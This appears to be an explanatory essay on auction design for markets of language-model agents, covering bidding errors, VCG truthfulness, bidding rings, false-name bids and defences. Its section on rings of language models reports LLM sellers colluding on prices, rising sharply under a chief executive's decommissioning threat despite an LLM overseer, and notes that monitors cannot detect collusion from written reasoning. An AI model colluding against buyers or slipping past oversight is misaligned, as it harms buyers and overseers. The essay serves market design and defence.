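The outcome of an auction can hide bidding errors. In a small experiment from August 2026, reported in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao ran second-price auctions among three agents with values such as $40, $65 and $90. They ran 30 auctions with each of two Llama models. The agent with the highest value won every auction. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid exactly its value in all 30 runs, but with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B it did so in only one.

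The smaller model's winning bids ranged from $75 to $100, although the winner's value was $90. These errors did no harm because the next-highest value was only $65. If a rival had valued the item at $85 and bid honestly, a bid of $75 would have lost. A good test therefore includes values that are close together. Thirty runs with widely spaced values provide little evidence about efficiency in a competitive market. Counting only exact bids as truthful also treats an error of one cent the same as an error of $15.

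Albayaydh and Zhao also report a bug in their first run with Llama 4 Scout. Their program took the first number in each answer as the bid, so it sometimes recorded a step number from the model's reasoning instead. This made the model look less truthful than it was until they fixed the program and repeated the run. Testers can catch such errors by keeping the full answers and checking some of them by hand.

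Errors can also arise between a model's reasoning and its final answer. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) examined small open models that had to choose the best bid from data on the available options. Most of the loss came from limits on reasoning length, the way the test asked for the final answer, and the final choice itself, while arithmetic caused little of it. Models sometimes passed over the best option in their own written calculations, and they tended to choose the highest bid. Replacing a model's answer with a calculator's bid whenever the answer disagreed with the model's own numbers recovered most of the loss.

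Strategic reporting also matters outside auctions. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported their preferences honestly more often than people did under comparable rules. But the models were not always honest more often under a rule that never rewards lying than under one that sometimes does.

### One phrase in the instructions

Language models can also bid low when the same auction repeats. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents with equal, constant values bid against each other in 300 consecutive first-price auctions. Each agent saw its last 100 results and could leave notes for its next turn. After every auction, each agent learned the lowest bid that would have won.

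All the agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit and to explore different strategies. One version of the prompt added that lower bids reduce payments and so raise profits after a win. The other added that higher bids make winning more likely. Both statements are true of any first-price auction.

Each agent earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction with the first version and 0.6% with the second. For a $10 item, the seller's average revenue was therefore about $7.70 with the first version and $9.88 with the second. Announcing the lowest winning bid had made Q-learners compete, but it did not stop these agents from bidding low.

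The auction experiment had only 24 runs, 12 for each version, and its data date from March 2024. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to repeat a related experiment in which two sellers set prices. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly. They did not repeat the auctions, so the size of the effect there with current models is unknown.

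*MarketBench* offers some evidence from newer models. In its later auctions, changing the prompt affected the bids more than changing the payment rule affected how accurately the auction assigned tasks. An operator controls the payment rule but usually cannot see the instructions that principals give their agents.

### Does VCG fail when preferences depend on the prompt?

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, draws the much stronger conclusion that VCG cannot make honest reporting a dominant strategy for language-model agents. The same model may prefer different outcomes under different prompts, and Guo argues that some combination of prompts will always let at least one agent profit by lying.

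Guo considers two outcomes, a and a′. Under its current prompt, agent 1 values a at D dollars more than a′. The other agents together value a at α dollars more than a′, where α is negative if they prefer a′. VCG chooses a when agent 1 is honest. Guo then supposes that agent 1 reports the preferences it would have had under the other prompt, which changes the outcome to a′, and calculates that agent 1 gains α − D by lying. The others' values could make α larger than D, so the lie could benefit agent 1.

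The calculation reverses the sign of the VCG payment. VCG charges an agent for the loss it causes the others, so agent 1's charge rises by α when its lie changes the outcome to a′. It also loses D in value. Its gain from lying is therefore

−D − α = −(D + α).

This cannot be positive. VCG chose a after an honest report because a had at least as much total value as a′, so D + α is zero or more.

For example, suppose three agents must choose between two shared datasets. Agent 1 values the first $2 more than the second, and the other two together value it $3 more. If agent 1 is honest, the group gets the first dataset and agent 1 pays nothing. If agent 1 lies so that the group gets the second, it loses $2 in value and pays $3 for the harm to the others, leaving it $5 worse off. In Guo's calculation, it would instead receive $3 for causing that harm and end up $1 better off.

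Correcting the sign removes the supposed counterexample, and no other choice of prompts can produce one. The standard proof shows that, whatever value the agent has when it reports, no false report does better than a truthful one. This holds whether the value is $10 or $4, so it doesn't matter that a different prompt would have produced a different value. Guo's discussion assumes that agents know their values under the prompt they actually receive, which is enough for the standard theorem given quasi-linear utility, private values and an exact allocation.

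### Whose value counts

Prompt-dependent preferences create a problem for the principal. Suppose an hour is worth $10 to A's principal, but the wording of the instructions leads A to treat it as worth $4. In a second-price auction, A honestly bids $4 and loses to B's bid of $6. A bid of $10 would have won the hour at a price of $6, so the principal misses a $4 gain, and the hour goes to a user who values it less.

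VCG worked as intended here, because a report of $10 was in the principal's interest. The agent failed to represent its principal. Welfare should count the principal's value, since the principal pays for the hour and uses it. If that value really changes, for instance because a deadline has moved, the agent should report the new figure.

The table separates this failure from two others. The hour is worth $10 to the principal in every case, and the highest rival bid is $6 in the first two.

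| Value the agent works out | Its bid | Result for the principal | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $4 | Misses a $4 gain | The agent's representation of its principal |
| $10 | $5 | Misses a $4 gain | The agent's bidding |
| $10 | $5 | Gains more than with a bid of $10 | The truthfulness of the auction |

The experiments with assigned values cannot detect the first failure, because the tester tells the model what the item is worth. A principal can test for it by describing the same need in several ways and asking the agent each time what the hour is worth. If the answers differ, a better payment rule won't help. Consistent answers are not enough either, because in Fish's experiment one phrase in the prompt changed the agents' bids even though their values stayed the same.

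Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof rules as the remedy. They can help an agent that knows its value but misunderstands a sealed auction. They don't correct a wrong value, so an agent that would have mistakenly bid $4 in a sealed auction will drop out of a clock auction at $4.

A clock auction can even increase errors if the agent's view of its value changes during the auction. Suppose A has a 1% chance of misreading its instructions at each 50-cent step, and leaves when it does. By the time B drops out at $6, there is an 11% chance that A has already left. In a sealed auction, A would make only one decision, with a 1% chance of error. In Guo's formula, the limit on errors from changing preferences also grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

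A principal can avoid much of this by setting a numerical value for the resource before the auction starts. In a truthful auction, an ordinary program can then bid that number, so the language model only has to work out what the resource is worth.

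## Guarding against collusion and false names

The proof that honest bidding is best in a second-price or VCG auction varies one agent's bid and holds the others fixed, so it shows only that an agent controlling one bid cannot profit by lying. It does not cover two agents that plan their bids together, or one participant that bids under two names, because the liar then also controls a bid that helps set its price.

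Colluding and bidding under false names are both easier for software than for people. A principal can copy an agent in seconds and register the copy with a new e-mail address. Agents that bid on behalf of competing firms may also run the same model, or come from one developer who could make them all follow the same plan.

### Bidding rings under the two single-item rules

A *bidding ring* is a group of bidders that agree not to compete with one another. Suppose a GPU hour is worth $10 to agent A and $8 to agent B. If both bid honestly in a second-price auction, A wins and pays $8. If B agrees to bid zero, A still bids $10 but pays nothing, and can share the $8 it saves with B. The agreement needs no enforcement, because B could win only by outbidding A, and would then pay $10 for an hour worth $8 to it.

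Suppose agents A and B value a resource at $10 and $8, and they form a ring to keep the price down and let A win. In a first-price auction, the ring saves money only if A lowers its own bid. If A bids $1, it stands to gain $9, but B can bid just above $1 and gain almost $7. A would have to pay B that much to stick to the agreement, which would leave A about $2. A could have earned the same $2 without a ring by bidding just over $8.

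Robinson (1985), in *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, showed that bidding rings are stable in open ascending auctions, where the incentives match the second-price case, but not in sealed first-price auctions. Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues, in *Bidding Rings and the Design of Anti-Collusion Measures for Auctions and Procurements*, advise sellers who fear collusion to use sealed bids, by which they mean the first-price rule. They add that a ring in an ascending auction does not need to know its members' values, as long as no member bids while another member is bidding.

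In a sealed second-price auction, the ring has to work out in advance which member should bid. *Bidding Clubs in First-Price Auctions* describes a solution that Graham and Marshall published in 1987. The members first bid in a private auction, and only the winner enters the real auction. The winner pays its saving, $8 in the example, to a "ring center", which pays the members. If the center fixes its payments to members beforehand, the private auction is a second-price auction, so members have no reason to lie to one another.

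A first-price auction protects the seller from a bidding ring only if the ring's members are free to cheat on it. Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, found that a ring that cannot control its members' bids can end all competition among them in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price one. A developer whose software bids for both A and B may have that control, which would stop B from cheating by bidding $1.01.

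*Collusion and Information Revelation in Auctions* reports a laboratory experiment with people in which first-price auctions also produced no less collusion than second-price auctions. Failed attempts to collude distorted the bidding that followed, which reduced efficiency and the seller's revenue.

The ranking is reversed for simple learning algorithms such as Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners, which tend to bid low under the first-price rule. Robinson's argument depends on B recognizing that it would gain $7 by cheating, but a Q-learner has to discover that gain by trial and may later return to low bids. An operator that chooses the first-price rule to break up deliberate rings may therefore get low bids from agents that never agreed to collude.

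### Rings of language models

Language models can form collusive rings by talking to one another. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, had five buyers and five sellers, all language models, trade for 30 rounds. Each unit cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and the researchers took the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. The sellers were GPT-4.1 agents instructed to maximise profit. In most versions of the experiment, they could message one another once per round.

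Some sellers also received a message from a chief executive, who threatened to decommission agents that did not keep healthy profit margins. Others learned that an overseer, also a language model, was reading their messages and that they could lose their trading licence for colluding.

| Sellers' situation | Average price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $86.18–89.69 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $88.06–92.87 |
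| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $85.15–87.30 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $95.84–96.60 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $95.65–96.55 |

Messaging made the sellers coordinate more and ask for more, but its effect on actual prices was small, and the intervals overlap. The pressure had a much larger effect, and the overseer did almost nothing to reduce it. What the principal wrote in the prompt mattered a great deal, as it did in the auctions that Fish and colleagues ran.

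A forum report, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, describes a similar market with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. The prompts explained how to send messages but did not suggest coordinating. Sellers proposed minimum prices and took turns winning. Another model, o3, read the logs and scored the agents' conduct for illegality out of 10. Grok 4 scored 7 or more in 75% of its games, DeepSeek R1 in 71%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39% and GPT-4o in 23%. These scores reflect one model's reading of the messages and do not measure what buyers lost. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

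Agents can also coordinate without messages. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two bidders lowered their bids together over runs of 10 rounds. Their prompt had told them to establish low bids and to punish a rival that exploited them, so the experiment shows that they can collude when instructed but doesn't show whether they would do so unprompted. In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, language models in repeated Dutch auctions coordinated on when to accept the price without communicating, but competed once there were more bidders. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that more competitors also weaken collusion among agents that set prices.

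It is less clear whether a shared model makes rings more likely. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how two sellers that take pricing advice from the same language model can end up colluding. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that mixing different models does not change the average level of collusion, only who profits from it, so an operator should not rely on variety alone. In Agrawal's experiment, a mixed group of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers averaged $89.37, compared with $91.44 for an all-GPT group and $88.63 for an all-Claude group.

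The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated markets. It also warns that monitors cannot detect collusion just by reading a model's written reasoning, because in one study the model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level.

### One bidder with two names

A *false-name bid* is a bid that one participant submits under an additional identity. It can be very profitable under VCG, but it is useless in a second-price auction for one item, where an extra bid can only raise the price.

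Suppose agent 1 wants two GPUs together and values the pair at $10. A rival values the pair at $8 and should lose. Instead, the rival registers twice and bids $10 for GPU A under one name and $10 for GPU B under the other. The bids total $20, so the operator accepts both. If either name were absent, the best total for the remaining bidders would be $10, which is what they already receive in the chosen allocation, so each name pays nothing under VCG. The rival gets both GPUs free, and welfare falls from $10 to $8.

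VCG revenue can fall this low even when the two bidders really are separate and honest. An attacker using two names deliberately recreates that situation, because each false bid makes the other name's win appear to impose no loss on anyone.

Agents can also profit from false names in procurement. In the five-step job described earlier, an agent that could do every step would receive $30 instead of $10 by posing as five agents.

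The attack can backfire. Suppose agent 1 is absent and the only other bidder offers $6 for a single GPU. Each false name displaces that bid and must pay $6, so the attacker pays $12 for a pair worth $8 to it. Because of this risk, honest bidding can be a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) studies auctions of two identical items in which each bidder wants either one item or both. With two bidders, honest bidding under a single name is an equilibrium if the chance that a bidder wants only one item is at least two-thirds, whatever the distribution of values per item. With three or more bidders, no such threshold works for every distribution.

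An attacker that can withdraw bids after seeing the result avoids most of the risk. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) treats this as a separate and stronger form of manipulation. In the example, the rival would withdraw its bids under both names after seeing that it owed $12.

### Why no efficient rule is safe in general

An auction is *false-name-proof* if reporting true values under a single name is a dominant strategy for every participant, even one that could use several names. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) proved that no auction for combinations of items is both false-name-proof and efficient in general. The proof uses three situations. In each, agent 2 wants two GPUs together and values the pair at $12.

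1. Agents 1 and 3 each want one GPU, a different one, and value it at $7. Efficiency gives them the GPUs, since $14 is more than $12. Agent 1 would also have to win with any value above $5, and an honest agent cannot pay more than its value. Agent 1 therefore pays at most $5, or it would report a value just above $5. The same holds for agent 3.
2. Agent 3 leaves, and agent 1 values each GPU at $7 and the pair at $14. It should win both. It can pay at most $10, or it would split into two names and pay at most $5 under each.
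3. Agent 1 now values each GPU at $5.50 and the pair at $11, so agent 2 should win. But if agent 1 claims the $14 value, it wins and pays at most $10, for a gain of at least $1. Honesty is no longer its best strategy.

The argument applies to any payment rule, so an operator cannot avoid the problem by replacing VCG, but it does depend on agent 2 needing a pair. Yokoo and colleagues also proved that VCG is false-name-proof if resources are substitutes for every agent. For example, a sale of identical machines is safe if each extra machine is worth no more to an agent than the last. Agents' reported values must meet this condition as well as their true values, because an agent that falsely claims to need a pair could make false names profitable for another agent. The operator can enforce this by refusing bids that violate the condition.

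*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* gives a different condition, which depends only on the other bidders. An agent cannot gain from false names if the others' combined value for the items is *submodular*, meaning that an extra item never adds more value to a larger collection than to a smaller one. It is not enough for each of the other bidders' values to be submodular separately.

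VCG can be vulnerable to collusion even when it is safe from false names. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, one agent values GPU A at $10, GPU B at $9 and the pair at $18, and another has the same values with A and B swapped. If they bid honestly, each gets its favorite, pays $8 and gains $2. If each claims to want only its favorite, they get the same GPUs, pay nothing and gain $10 each.

### Defences and what they cost

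Identity checks are the most direct way to stop false names. If the operator knows that two accounts have one owner, it can treat them as a single bidder when it computes the payments. However, the checks take time and put off principals that want privacy, and a determined owner can get a friend to register. *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* (Marshall and Marx) describes Russian oil and gas lease auctions that required at least two registered bidders. Many of the auctions with exactly two ended after one bid, and many of the bidders in them never won a lease. Apparently, the real bidder had often registered twice or arranged for someone else to register.

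An **entry fee** would have to be at least $4 per name to remove the $8 profit from the two-name attack. The same fee would keep out agents 2 and 3 in the earlier VCG example, which gained only $3 each by bidding honestly. A refundable **deposit** is less burdensome and prevents attackers from abandoning bids, but it does not deter an attacker that is willing to keep what it wins.

Reserve prices limit the damage from both kinds of manipulation. With a reserve of $4 per GPU, the bidder using two names pays $8 and gains nothing. In the single-item example, a reserve of $5 makes the ring pay $5, still less than the $8 that honest bidding would have brought in. However, reserves leave some GPUs idle even though somebody wanted them. Attracting more independent bidders can work better. Rawat cites a classic result that, without collusion, one additional bidder raises revenue more than the best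 reserve price does.

**False-name-proof rules** reduce welfare. The simplest is to sell everything as one bundle in a second-price auction, which would achieve $10 of welfare instead of $13 in the earlier VCG example. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents a rule that did better than the single bundle in simulations. But Gafni and colleagues cite a proof that, under reasonable conditions, no false-name-proof auction of m items can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the best possible welfare, which is two-thirds for two GPUs and about 2% for 100.

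**Hiding information** makes it harder for a ring to police its members. A ring usually collects money from the member that wins, so the others need to know who won. If the operator conceals the bidders' identities, a member can win under an unknown name and keep the money. Marshall and Marx also recommend limiting what bidders see during an ascending auction. In US auctions of radio spectrum, bidders sent signals in the last three digits of very large bids. An operator could prevent this by accepting only round numbers.

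In a market of software agents, secrecy makes a dishonest auctioneer harder to catch and removes the data on winning bids that made the Q-learners compete. It is also less useful against agents that bid against each other every day, because Marshall and Marx's results concern single auctions.

**Predicting who is colluding** is a newer approach. *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) describes an auction of identical items in which each bidder can win at most one. A classifier labels each bidder as honest or colluding. The operator uses the bids of the apparently honest group to set a single price that no winner can lower by changing their own bid. It offers the items to that group first, then sells any that are left to the suspected colluders at the same price. If the labels are right, honest bidding is best for everyone, including the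 colluders.

In simulated sales of 10 items to 110 bidders, collusion by 90% of the bidders cut VCG revenue to 49% of its honest level when values were evenly spread, and to 39% when they followed an exponential distribution. With perfect labels, the new rule kept revenue to at least 93% of the honest VCG level in the first case and 80% in the second. Even when the rule labelled bidders by tossing a coin, revenue, total welfare and honest bidders' welfare all stayed above 80% of their honest VCG levels with evenly spread values and above 57% with the exponential distribution, however many bidders colluded.

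The main drawback is that honest agents wrongly suspected by the classifier have to wait for leftover resources. Kudva and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, these mistakes do more harm than missing a real colluder. A classifier that relies on low bids would make many of them, because agents that maximise return on investment also bid low in first-price auctions without colluding, as Bichler and colleagues stress.
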